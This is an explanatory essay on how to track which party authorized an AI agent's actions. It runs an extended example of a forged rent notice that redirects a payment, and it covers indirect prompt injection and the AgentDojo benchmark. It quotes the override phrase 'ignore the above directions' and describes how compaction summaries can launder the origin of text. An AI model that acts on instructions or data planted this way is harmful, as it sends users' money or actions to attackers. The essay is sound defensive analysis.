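# Tracking Which Party Authorized What in Multi-Agent and Tool-Using Transcripts

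## The parties in an agent's transcript and what authorization means

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as searching a mailbox, editing a file, running a program or spending money. During a task, the model reads standing instructions from the company behind the product, requests from the user, content from websites and documents, reports from other agents, and its own earlier output. Each writer of this text is a party to the task. A principal is a party entitled to give the agent instructions. The transcript is the full sequence of text that the model reads and writes during the task.

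Mixing up the parties used to do little harm, because a chatbot could only give a bad answer, but agents now handle money. Bonk (2026), in *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*, reported that ChatGPT's new Wallet feature will let its agents make purchases on a user's behalf. A user who shares a bank account this way needs some assurance that the agent will make payments only on a principal's orders.

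### One stream of text

A chat window shows separate speech bubbles, but the model receives a single string. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that this string combines the product's instructions, the user's messages, the output of tools, and the model's own replies and reasoning. Software cuts the string into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next one. The model has only this string and what it learned in training, so if someone rewrites one of its earlier replies, it has no second record to compare.

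The harness is the software around the model that assembles the transcript, runs the tools and passes messages. It marks the parts of the string with role tags, whose names differ between developers. Ye and colleagues use five: system, user, think (the model's private reasoning), assistant and tool. The user tag marks a human request to act on, while the tool tag marks outside data that the model should not treat as instructions. Users of a hosted product normally cannot forge a tag, because the provider's software turns a typed imitation into ordinary characters.

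In 2020 people typed "User:" and "Assistant:" by hand to make GPT-3 answer a question instead of continuing it with another one. With ChatGPT, software began inserting these labels as tags, and engineers later added tool and think tags as needs arose. OpenAI's harmony format also divides the model's output into channels for reasoning, commentary around tool calls, and the final answer.

A role tag is good evidence of how the harness handled a passage but weaker evidence of who wrote it. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models' behaviour, OpenAI (2025) uses the user role both for what end users type and as "a catch-all" for other data the model is meant to see. Developers may also send "assistant" messages that no model generated.

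When an agent fetches a document, the harness appends it to the stream as a new message under the tool tag and runs the model again. If a user pastes a document into the chat, it arrives under the user tag, beside the user's own words. A sub-agent, a second agent that takes on part of the job, commonly reports back the way a tool does, so a single tool-tagged passage can contain the sub-agent's own sentences, its paraphrase of an email and a line copied from that email. Long tasks also involve compaction, in which a model-written summary replaces earlier turns. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how the next stretch of work uses that summary as its working state. The summary may put a user's request and a sentence from a web page in the same paragraph.

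### Four questions about a rent payment

Ana asks her assistant to pay her 900-euro rent. The assistant has a mail sub-agent search her inbox, and the sub-agent reports a notice, written in the landlord's style, that gives a new account number for the rent. The assistant then proposes a call to its payment tool, send_money(recipient, amount), with the new account as the recipient and 900 as the amount. Should the harness let the call through?

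Who authorized an action depends on four things that people easily confuse. Attribution means deciding which party wrote a passage. Authority is a party's right to order a particular action, and delegation means passing some of that right to another party. Influence concerns which text actually caused the action. The answers can differ between two arguments of the same tool call.

| Question | Amount: 900 euros | Recipient: the new account |
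|---|---|---|
| Attribution: who wrote it? | Ana, in her request | The sub-agent wrote the report; the number comes from a notice of uncertain authorship |
| Authority: may that party order it? | Yes, the money is hers | No, neither the landlord nor an impostor may direct payments from Ana's account |
| Delegation: did a principal pass the right on? | Not needed | Ana wrote nothing that clearly does so |
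| Influence: which text caused it? | Ana's request | The notice, by way of the report |

Ana asked for a payment of this size, so the call as a whole looks like what she wanted. The problem is in one argument, so a system that tracks authorization only for whole actions will miss it. A harness that checked only whether she had requested a payment, for example, would allow the call.

The tool tag correctly marks the passage as something a tool or sub-agent returned, but it does not identify who wrote the notice. The writing style does not help either, since anyone with an old letter from the landlord can imitate it. Provenance, the record of where a piece of text came from and what was done to it, would help. The mail server's data on the sender would be a start, but a sub-agent that writes a two-line report may well leave it out.

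Now suppose the notice is genuine. The landlord may decide where he wants to receive his rent, so his notice is good evidence of the account number, but it does not make him a principal of Ana's assistant. The notice need not contain an order. "Rent is now payable to the following account" is a factual claim, which may be true or false. If the claim is false, an agent that refuses every command it finds in an email could still copy the number and send the money to a thief.

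What Ana delegates depends on her wording. If she had written "pay it to the account in his latest email", she would have let her landlord choose the recipient for one payment. "Pay my rent" is more ambiguous. It can be read as permission to look up whatever the payment requires, and an assistant that never looked anything up would be of little use. But it is much harder to read it as permission to act on an unverified change of bank details, and a mistake would cost her 900 euros.

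One way to test whether the notice influenced the payment is to run the task again without it. If the recipient changes and the amount stays at 900, the notice caused the choice of recipient. A log alone shows only that the assistant read the report before it proposed the payment. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on recording what agents do, distinguishes what happened in a run from what influenced the outcome and from what evidence supports it. According to the survey, a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false memory can cause an action without providing any support for it. The new account number likewise has a cause but, so far, no good support. Among the 71 works they reviewed, Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that covers the whole chain of provenance and little reporting of logs protected against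 tampering. They found those works by following citations from fifteen starting works, so they may have missed some.

### Who may instruct a model under the developers' rules

Two developers have published detailed rules on whose instructions count. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new edition groups the rules under five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

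Underneath lies a ranking that OpenAI calls the chain of command. It has five levels of authority, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) describes from the revised text:

- Root rules come from the Spec itself, and no message can override them.
- System rules come from OpenAI and may vary with the product or the user's age. Developers and users cannot change them.
- Developer-level rules are open to change by the developer.
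- User-level rules give way when the user explicitly sets them aside.
- Guidelines give way even to an implicit cue from context.

The October 2025 edition has a further rank below these, headed "No Authority", which covers tool messages, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted or untrusted text inside anyone else's message. The model should ignore instructions in this material unless an applicable higher-ranked instruction delegates authority to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new editions and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", so the older wording is probably still a fair guide. He also noted two additions relevant to agents, a heading for manipulation by third parties in the list of risks and a rule that forbids the model from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step.

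Delegation under these rules has limits. In one example from the 2025 edition, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has altered the page, which now contains orders to disable two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. Although the user did delegate to the page, OpenAI wants the model to stop and ask when it finds those orders. In another example, the user pastes in an article on productivity that ends with a request to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them. The role tag doesn't help here because everything arrived as user text, so the model should ask whether the user meant the request. In both cases, the model should confirm before taking any action that could cause harm if it is unclear where the instruction came from. An agent that hands out work to sub-agents must also keep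 them within the scope it agreed with its own user, including spending limits.

According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI's revised Spec includes a case close to Ana's, in which an agent pays invoices automatically but checks with the user first when the bank details have changed. The revision also requires the model to keep what a user said apart from what the model inferred. For the rent, Ana said "900 euros", while "she wants it sent to the new account" is an inference. But the revision also moves the rule on limiting side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly relax it. Mowshowitz regretted this change, though he passed on an AI model's opinion that it changes little in practice.

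Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes a different approach in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026). The document names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. Its "principal hierarchy" gives each appropriate trust and weight. The constitution treats documents, search results and tool outputs as information, so an instruction inside an email is a fact about the email, not an order. The same rule covers the reports that sub-agents send back to the agent directing them. The mail sub-agent's report therefore has no more authority to redirect Ana's rent than the notice has.

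OpenAI ranks instructions by level, while Askell and Carlsmith mostly prefer good judgment to fixed rules. They concede that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate, and they favour them where errors would be serious or where loose commitments would encourage people to manipulate the model. Payments to a stranger's account seem to meet both conditions.

Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI writes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. Both sets of rules also depend on the model recognizing tool text as tool text, which is in doubt. Ye and colleagues report that models often judge where text came from by its writing style instead of its tag, a failure they call role confusion. Tests of how well models follow the ranking of instructions show how much this matters in practice.

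### Prompt injection and the AgentDojo benchmark

Early language model applications joined the developer's prompt to whatever the user typed, and people found that a line such as "ignore the above directions" could make a translation bot stop translating. In September 2022, the programmer Simon Willison named this problem prompt injection, after SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Database programmers mostly solved their problem by sending commands and data separately, but that fix isn't available for a language model, which receives both in a single stream.

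In Willison's examples, the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that it could be someone else. They planted instructions in material that an application would later retrieve, such as a web page or an email, and the model followed them while serving an innocent user. They called this indirect prompt injection, which is the kind that threatens Ana. In general, prompt injection is text from a party without authority that gets the model to act as if a principal had written it.

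Much of the later research uses AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, to measure the danger. It places an agent in a simulated office, chat workspace, travel agency or bank, gives it a job from a user, and hides an attacker's instruction in the data that the agent's tools return. Researchers report three figures: the share of jobs the agent completes when nobody attacks, the share it completes under attack, and the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent takes the action the attacker wanted. The first two figures are needed to interpret the third, because an agent that refused to open any mail would have an attack success rate of zero but would fail at jobs that require reading mail, such as paying Ana's rent.

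AgentDojo scores outcomes, so a low attack success rate shows that the money wasn't transferred, but not whether the model knew who had written the notice or had only learned to recognize a familiar trick. Ye and colleagues think familiarity explains much of the success. They point out that leading models of late 2025 scored almost perfectly on standard injection benchmarks, while skilled people who could rephrase and retry their attacks succeeded nearly every time. Leading developers have since moved towards testing with attacks that adapt.

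Theory can establish what a system must track to answer the four questions. Experiments inside models can show whether a model represents who wrote a passage and acts on that representation, and behavioural tests can show how often it obeys the wrong party. Benchmarks of label-tracking systems can show what outside enforcement blocks and how much work it leaves unfinished. Measurements from deployment can show how often such situations arise in real use, and incident reports can show that a particular failure has happened at least once.

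## Theory: what access control and information flow require

### The confused deputy

Operating-system designers met a version of Ana's problem in the 1970s. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable code, kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the company gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. People who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had its licence and let it overwrite the billing records.

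The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler did. Hardy could find no faulty line in the compiler, because writing output to whatever file the user named had been correct until the company added the licence. He concluded that the compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and no way to indicate which it was using. He called such a program a confused deputy.

Ana's assistant is in the same position. It can move money because Ana gave it access to her account. The new account number comes from the notice, whose author has no right over her money. Once the assistant puts that number into send_money, the bank receives a valid request from an authorized client. Nothing in the request shows that someone other than Ana chose the recipient.

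Hardy considered having the compiler reject sensitive file names, but new sensitive files kept appearing and some users had good reasons to write to that directory. Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler specify whose authority it was using, so an attempt to open the billing file on the user's authority would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the scheme did not generalize well.

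Hardy came to prefer capabilities. A capability is a reference that identifies a thing and carries the right to use it, so knowing a thing's name is not enough to pass on a right to it. Ana would give her assistant the right to pay her landlord's existing account instead of a general right to send money anywhere. The account number in the notice would then give the assistant no right to pay that account. But if the landlord really did change accounts, the assistant could not pay the new one until Ana issued a new capability.

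### The logic of "says" and "speaks for"

In a network, a request often passes through several machines, each reporting what another party wanted. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) presents a logic for deciding when to grant such a request. It uses "principal" for anything that can make a statement, including machines, communication channels and cryptographic keys. Being a party in this broad sense does not imply a right to give orders.

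| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A says s | Party A makes the statement s, which may be a fact or a request |
| A controls s | If A says s, then s holds |
| A speaks for B | Whatever A says also counts as said by B |
| B quoting A says s | B says that A says s |

The guard of a resource grants a request if the request follows from the statements the guard has received and the premises it has adopted. In the rent example, the harness is the guard. Ana says "pay 900 euros", and one of the harness's premises is that Ana controls payments from her account, so the amount is authorized.

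Now suppose that the task runs long and a compactor, the model that writes summaries during compaction, produces the line "Ana wants the rent sent to the new account". The harness has learned this much:

compactor says (Ana says "pay the new account")

The harness can act only on the inner statement about what Ana said, and no axiom lets it drop the outer "compactor says". It would need a further premise, that the compactor controls statements about what Ana said. Some harnesses skip this step by inserting the summary as a user message. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) use the terms of this logic to describe the result. The compactor is quoting the user, but the harness lets it speak for her without her consent.

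The extra premise would be safe to assume for a program that copied Ana's messages character by character. When a model paraphrases a transcript that contains both her words and a stranger's, the premise has to be tested by measuring the model's accuracy. The mail sub-agent's report has the same problem at another layer, because the sub-agent quotes a notice that may itself misquote the landlord.

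Abadi and colleagues distinguish quoting, in which B attributes a request to A, from certified delegation, in which A has also issued a certificate naming B as her delegate. Without the certificate, the guard has evidence that B attributed the request to A, but none that A wanted B to act for her. They consider quoting alone hardly satisfactory in general, and signed tokens for agents are an attempt to supply the missing certificate. Their logic does not cover timing, so it cannot distinguish a new request from a replayed one. If someone resubmitted Ana's March rent payment request to the harness in April, it would still count as her request.

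The logic is also useful when the notice contains only a factual claim. Suppose Ana had written "pay my rent to whatever account my landlord uses". The harness could then derive a payment to account X from these premises:

- Ana says "if X is my landlord's account, pay X", and she controls such orders.
- The landlord controls the statement "X is my account".
- The notice says "X is the landlord's account".
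- The notice speaks for the landlord.

Without the premise that the notice speaks for the landlord, the payment does not follow, however reasonable the notice sounds.

### Labels that travel with data

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved that capabilities alone do not prevent every confused deputy attack, using what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks. An attacker can designate a target implicitly, by influencing which of the things a program already has the right to use it chooses. For example, if Ana has let her assistant pay both her landlord and a letting agency, a false notice could lead it to pay the wrong one. Rajani and colleagues found restrictions under which capabilities do suffice, but these would make a programming language useless for almost all practical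 purposes. Their less restrictive defence tracks where data came from.

Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) provided the basic model, in which each piece of data carries a label and a rule determines which labels may flow into which. She was mainly concerned with secrecy, such as keeping top secret data out of unclassified files. Her labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a lowest label above both, called their join.

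In the rent example, the label on a piece of data can be the set of parties who may have influenced it. Ana's request has the label {Ana}, and the notice has the label {notice's author}. Anything computed from both has the label {Ana, notice's author}, because the join of two sets is their union. The harness could then require that the recipient of any payment have exactly the label {Ana}.

Denning's rule for computed values labels the result of f(a₁, …, aₙ) with the join of the labels of a₁ to aₙ, whatever the function f does. She reasoned that a + b is a copy of a when b is zero, so a system that permitted the sum but prohibited the copy would be inconsistent.

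Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, credit Biba with observing that integrity is the mirror image of secrecy. Secrecy keeps information from the wrong destinations, and integrity keeps out information from the wrong sources. Under Biba's strict rule, a process may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and write only to places no more trustworthy than itself. A payment assistant that obeyed this rule could not open Ana's mail. Biba's milder "low-water mark" rule lets a process read anything but lowers its level to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read. Under this rule, the assistant could open the notice but could not pay anyone afterwards.

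Integrity is only partly the mirror image of confidentiality, because a system can damage integrity without any outside influence. An assistant that had read only Ana's words might still mistype the account number, and no information-flow rule would catch the mistake.

### Noninterference and implicit flow

The property that labels are meant to enforce is noninterference. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, defines it as the absence of any influence from one party's actions on the outputs another party later sees. For integrity, let t be the trusted input, u the untrusted input, and F(t, u) the part of the agent's action that needs protection, such as the recipient of a payment. Noninterference requires:

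for all t, u and u′: F(t, u) = F(t, u′)

Ana's assistant satisfies this definition if it would pay the same account whatever the notice contained. Rerunning the task without the notice compares only one u with one u′. The definition covers every possible notice, so getting the same recipient both times proves little. Sabelfeld and Myers similarly describe secrecy as a property of all of a program's possible executions taken together, so a log of one run cannot establish it.

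A language model also picks its words partly at random, so F(t, u) may differ between two runs on identical input. A useful definition therefore has to compare the probabilities of the outcomes. Requiring only that u leave the *set* of possible outcomes unchanged is far too weak, because unrestricted sampling gives every token some chance of appearing, and so a payment to the thief is possible, if very unlikely, under any notice. Sabelfeld and Myers describe a similar failure in programs with several parallel threads, which can pass the set-based test and still leak a secret through the order in which the threads run.

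Influence takes two routes through a program. In an explicit flow, data moves directly from one place to another, as when the assistant copies the account number from the notice into the payment. In an implicit flow, data affects a decision:

if the notice threatens eviction, then send_money(old account, 900)

Both arguments come from Ana, so checking them would reveal no problem, but whoever wrote the notice decided whether she paid today.

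Implicit flows are hard to catch while a program runs, because information also passes through steps that the program does *not* take. Denning illustrates this with a program by Fenton in which a is secret and b and c start out false and public:

if not a, then c := true; if not c, then b := true

At the end, b always equals a. When a is true, the program skips the first assignment, so c stays false and keeps its public label. The second test then depends only on data labeled public, so b becomes true with a public label. When a is false, c becomes true and is labeled secret, while b stays false and public. In both cases, the program has copied the secret into a variable labeled public. The monitor misses this because it updates labels only when an assignment happens, and skipping an assignment also reveals information.

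In the same way, an email saying that someone has already paid this month's rent might lead Ana's assistant not to pay it. The harness would have no tool call to inspect, and Ana would first learn of the missed payment from her landlord.

### Why one model call joins every label

A language model computes its output from the whole transcript, so Denning's rule gives the output the join of every label in the transcript. After the assistant has read the sub-agent's report, everything it writes carries the label {Ana, sub-agent, notice's author}, including both "900" and the new account number. Ana stated the amount herself, but the label records who *could* have influenced it, and a different notice might have announced a rent increase.

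The harness then appends the output to the transcript, and every later call reads it. Compaction doesn't help, since a summary inherits the labels of what it summarizes. Sabelfeld and Myers call this steady rise "label creep", and they judge systems that assign labels purely at run time too restrictive for general use. Label creep is very fast in an agent. Once a single email from a stranger enters the transcript, a harness that requires the label {Ana} for payments must block all of them, including a payment to the account Ana has used for years.

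Denning and Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977) offers a remedy for ordinary programs. It shows how a compiler can examine a program before it runs and prove that certain results cannot depend on certain inputs. Sabelfeld and Myers explain that this is more precise than monitoring because a monitor observes only the path the program took. A compiler can check every path and confirm, for instance, that the code after an "if" statement runs regardless of the condition.

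The same analysis is almost useless on a language model. A model runs as a fixed series of multiplications by its weights, the numbers set in training, and this program is the same for every task. Each new token can depend on every token before it, so a compiler would correctly report that everything may depend on everything. Designers can instead divide the work among several model calls and keep the notice out of the call that decides on payments. CaMeL and FIDES, two systems that track labels outside the model, both build on this idea.

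### Endorsement and its risks

If labels could only accumulate, new bank details from Ana's landlord could never become trusted. A usable system therefore needs endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. Cecchetti, whose dissertation concerns integrity in realistic systems, calls endorsement necessary in practice, although traditional information-flow systems give strong integrity guarantees only without it. Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, say that defining what security remains once a system permits such exceptions is a continuing challenge.

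In the rent example, the harness could show Ana the new account number and ask whether this month's rent should go there. If she agrees, she endorses only that number, and only for this payment. The rest of the notice remains untrusted, and so does the same number if it appears in next month's transfer.

The safety of an endorsement depends largely on who controls it. Cecchetti identifies two ways in which attackers can exploit unrestricted endorsement by violating its unstated assumptions, along with language rules that provably prevent both. In an agent, if the assistant drafts the question to Ana after reading the notice, the notice can influence the question. Asked "Shall I pay your rent as usual?", Ana would say yes without having seen the new number. It is safer for the harness to build the question from the exact arguments of the proposed call.

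Automatic endorsement takes less effort but proves less. A harness might accept any string in the format of a bank account number, which would keep out hidden orders but let through a thief's account number. Formal guarantees don't ensure that an endorsement was wise. Rajani and colleagues' definition of freedom from confused-deputy attacks exempts code that has explicitly agreed to act on another party's behalf, so a program could meet the definition and still send Ana's rent to a thief.

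### A limit on judging by text alone

Fei and colleagues proved a limit on how well a system can tell whether the notice is genuine by reading it, however clever the system is. They call a system text-only if nothing in its input besides the text itself shows who wrote which part. A model that judges the notice by reading it is text-only. The tool tag does not change this, because genuine and forged notices arrive through the same mail tool.

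Let t be everything the authorizer reads, including a notice that names an account. The text t follows a distribution P_L when the landlord wrote the notice and P_A when an attacker did. Let p_L and p_A be the probabilities, in each case, that the authorizer admits a payment to the account in the notice. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. The theorem is:

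p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

The proof is short. Given a text t, the authorizer admits the payment with some probability g(t) between 0 and 1. This probability depends only on t, because the authorizer has nothing else to go on. Averaging over texts gives:

p_L − p_A = Σ g(t) × [P_L(t) − P_A(t)]

The sum is largest when g(t) is 1 wherever the bracket is positive and 0 everywhere else. An authorizer with this g admits exactly the texts that are more likely to come from the landlord. The sum then equals the total variation distance, so the bound cannot be tightened. Building this authorizer would require knowing both distributions, however, and the attacker chooses one of them.

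Suppose 95% of genuine notices and 85% of forgeries are cleanly written, and the rest contain a spelling mistake. If the notices differ in no other way, the distance is 0.10. An authorizer that accepts only clean notices admits 95% of the genuine ones and 85% of the forgeries. At that distance, no text-only authorizer can admit as many genuine notices and fewer forgeries. To stop half the forgeries, a text-only authorizer would have to turn away at least 40% of the landlord's genuine notices.

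An attacker can shrink the distance to zero by matching the format of genuine notices and the kind of account number they give, provided nothing else in the transcript depends on who wrote the notice. Every text-only authorizer then admits forgeries exactly as often as genuine notices. An order addressed to an AI assistant is easier to spot because landlords do not normally write such things, and experiments on summaries by Fei and colleagues found that planted orders were easier to spot than planted data. A tenancy reference known only to Ana and her landlord would also increase the distance, until the attacker found it in an old letter.

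The bound limits how well an authorizer can tell notices apart, but it doesn't rule out a safe system. An authorizer that takes recipients only from Ana's own words refuses both kinds of notice, so p_L and p_A are both zero. The drawback is that it refuses the notice even when the landlord really has changed banks.

Authenticating the source gives the authorizer evidence beyond the text. Suppose the harness also receives a verified mark of the sender, which appears on 98% of genuine notices and, because some attackers have broken into the landlord's mailbox, on 1% of forgeries. An authorizer that simply checks for the mark admits genuine notices and forgeries at those rates, so the distance is now at least 0.97. In the logic of Abadi and colleagues, the mark supports the premise that the notice speaks for the landlord, but it doesn't show that Ana let him choose the account.

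Fei and colleagues proved that even when Ana's messages are authenticated, the bound still holds for any value she leaves to a document, because her verified words are the same whether the landlord or a thief wrote the notice. Their defence passes the user's authenticated messages to the authorizer unchanged, so it protects a recipient Ana has named but not one she leaves the notice to supply. They relate their theorem to Louck's proof that, for stored memory, no defence based on content or lineage is sound once an agent can launder a text's origin by summarizing it. A system therefore has to record the origin when it writes the memory.

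### How far the theorems carry over to language models

The text-only bound applies to language models because its proof allows g to be any function. The same limit holds whether a simple filter or the most capable model available does the judging. A better model may come closer to the limit but cannot pass it.

The logic of "says" applies to the harness, which is ordinary software and can be programmed not to treat a summary as Ana's own statement. The logic doesn't guarantee that the model will make the same distinction, because the model is prone to the role confusion that Ye and colleagues reported.

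Denning's join rule remains safe as long as the harness labels every input, which is difficult because the model's weights are an input too. If an attacker planted text in the training data, strict labeling would mark everything the model writes as untrusted, but anyone who deploys a model has in effect endorsed its weights.

Information flow is harder to track precisely in a language model. Denning warned that certification covers only the flows that a program specifies, so it can miss flows that occur when a language fails to check the bounds of an array. In a language model, nobody specified the flows from one passage to another, since they emerged in training. A log of what the assistant read is therefore not enough to establish whether the notice affected "900". The survey by Wang and colleagues classes a link as "candidate" when content could have flowed from a source to a claim but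 nobody has established that the source supports the claim.

Testing can reduce the uncertainty. If a developer swaps the notice for another in 300 independent trials and the recipient never changes, the developer can be 95% confident that such swaps change the recipient less than about 1% of the time. But this bound holds only for notices like those tested, and an attacker will look for one that is different. To justify giving "900" the label {Ana}, someone would have to show that the model took the number from Ana's message and would have done so whatever the notice contained.

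## Experiments on how models link facts to the right entity

Researchers have a method for testing questions about a model's internal computation, such as whether it took "900" from Ana's message. They have mostly used it on simpler material, such as who lives in which country or which box holds the map. When a model reads several such facts, it has to link each person or box to the right attribute, which is called entity binding. A model that loses track of which box holds the map will probably also lose track of who ordered a payment, but a model that does very well on the simpler facts could still get payments wrong.

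### Activation patching

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations encode information about the token and the text before it. The model uses an operation called attention to carry information from the activations of earlier tokens into those of later ones.

Activation patching tests what particular activations do. A researcher runs the model on one text and saves the activations at a chosen token, then runs the model on a second text and overwrites the activations at the matching token with the saved ones. If the model's answer changes as a hypothesis predicts, the activations carried the relevant information and the model used it. A probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as a role from the activations, shows only that the information is present.

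### Binding IDs

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) told models that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in. They proposed that a model attaches an abstract marker, called a binding ID, to each name and each country. Alice and France share marker 0, and Bob and Thailand share marker 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country with marker 1.

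If this is right, all the information the model needs about a country should be stored at the word for that country, a property the researchers called factorizability. Suppose a second text says that Carol lives in the capital of Peru and Dan in the capital of Kenya. Copying the activations for Peru over those for France should make the model place Alice in Lima and leave Bob in Bangkok, because Peru came first in its own text and so also carries marker 0. Swaps of this kind had the predicted effect. When the researchers replaced the person as well as the country, the model linked the new person to the new country. Its answers about the overwritten person were roughly even guesses.

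The model should also search by marker, regardless of a word's position. The models in the study receive each token's position as a separate signal, so Feng and Steinhardt could alter that signal until Alice and Bob had in effect traded places. The answers hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, but it shifted answers towards whichever country now came later, regardless of which person it belonged to.

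They then isolated the marker itself. Suppose the activations for a country are a sum of two parts, one for the country and one for the marker:

activations(France, marker 0) = f(France) + b(0)

Subtracting the first country's activations from the second's and averaging over many texts cancels out the countries and leaves b(1) − b(0), the difference between the two markers. Adding this difference to France's activations and subtracting it from Thailand's should swap the markers without changing the countries. Meta's LLaMA 30B answered at least 99% of the questions correctly before the swap and at most 3% after it, as one would expect if Alice and Bob had exchanged countries. Swapping the markers on the names as well brought accuracy back to at least 97%, and random changes had almost no effect.

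Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model from two families, but they also found a question-answering task that models solved with a different mechanism.

### Ordering IDs and lookbacks

The markers encode order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, used lists of seven objects in seven boxes and looked for the directions along which the boxes' activations varied most. The values along one direction rose from the first box to the last, and they called this information an ordering ID. When they shifted the first box's activations one step along that direction, Llama 2 7B named the second object instead of the first. Two steps usually gave the third, though the model sometimes repeated or skipped an object.

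This fits with position independence. The model records the order at each word as it reads, so moving a word afterwards changes little.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out how a model uses ordering IDs to track who believes what. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the question asks what one of them believes a container holds. The model copies the ordering IDs of the character and the container to the word for the drink, where they serve as an address. When the model processes the question, it makes a matching pair of copies, which serve as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the ordering ID of the right drink. A second lookup of the same kind retrieves the drink itself. Prakash and colleagues call each lookup a lookback.

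In one test, Bob's drink was beer, Carla's was coffee, and the question was about Carla. A second story reversed the order of the characters and used other drinks, so its correct answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. Patching late-layer activations from the second story into the first made the model answer "tea", because by those layers it had already retrieved the word. Patching middle layers made it answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The patch had transferred an instruction to retrieve the first drink, which was beer in the original story. The effect appeared consistently across 80 stories in Llama 3 70B.

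If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model creates another marker for that relation and uses it to add Carla's information to Bob's beliefs. Of the binding experiments, this experiment is most like a transcript in which one party reports on another.

### Three ways to retrieve a fact

Lists of two or three facts made order look sufficient. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 and found that models combine three methods. In their example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question asks what Tim loves. In a second text the question is about Ann, who comes second and loves pie. Copying the activations from the end of the second text into the first gives a different answer for each method:

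| Method | What the copied activations point to | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | Pie |

Models need the reflexive method because a token can't attend to the tokens after it. When a model reads "Tim", it has not yet reached "tea", so it can't store "tea" with the name to help answer a later question about who loves tea.

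Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and two of them on all ten tasks. When the list had 20 pairs, the positional method determined answers about the start and end of the list. For pairs in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and its signal often spread to neighbouring pairs. The other two methods usually compensated. A formula combining all three methods matched one model's predictions with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than assuming that every answer is equally likely.

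The researchers also put filler sentences between the pairs. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost vanished from the first half of the list, except for the first pair, and the lexical signal also weakened. An agent's transcript can easily contain that much text between a user's request and the resulting action.

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gives stronger evidence that models use order to link facts to entities. He measured how a model's activations change when the question switches from the first fact in a list to the second, and averaged the change over many lists. He then added this average to the activations for a question about the first fact of a new list, with new names. With the change added, the model selected the intended fact out of four in 84% of cases for Qwen 2.5 7B, 54% for a Gemma model and 36% for a Llama model. Adding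 random changes of equal size almost never had this effect.

The activations follow the order of facts rather than the order of names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of such cases, the activations for a question about her were closer to the pattern for a second fact than for a third. The patterns for later facts were also more similar to each other than those for early facts, and the first fact was the easiest to reach. Zhou's lists had at most eight facts, so his results don't rule out that models rely mainly on the other methods in longer lists. Nobody has shown what counts as one "fact" in a forty-line email.

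How much a model relies on order also depends on its design. Many models apply RoPE, which encodes token positions, uniformly in every layer. Newer hybrids vary the encoding between layers or omit it from some. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) tested 22 models from eight families on 29 binding tasks. All 13 uniform models relied more on position than any of the nine hybrids, which relied more on the words themselves.

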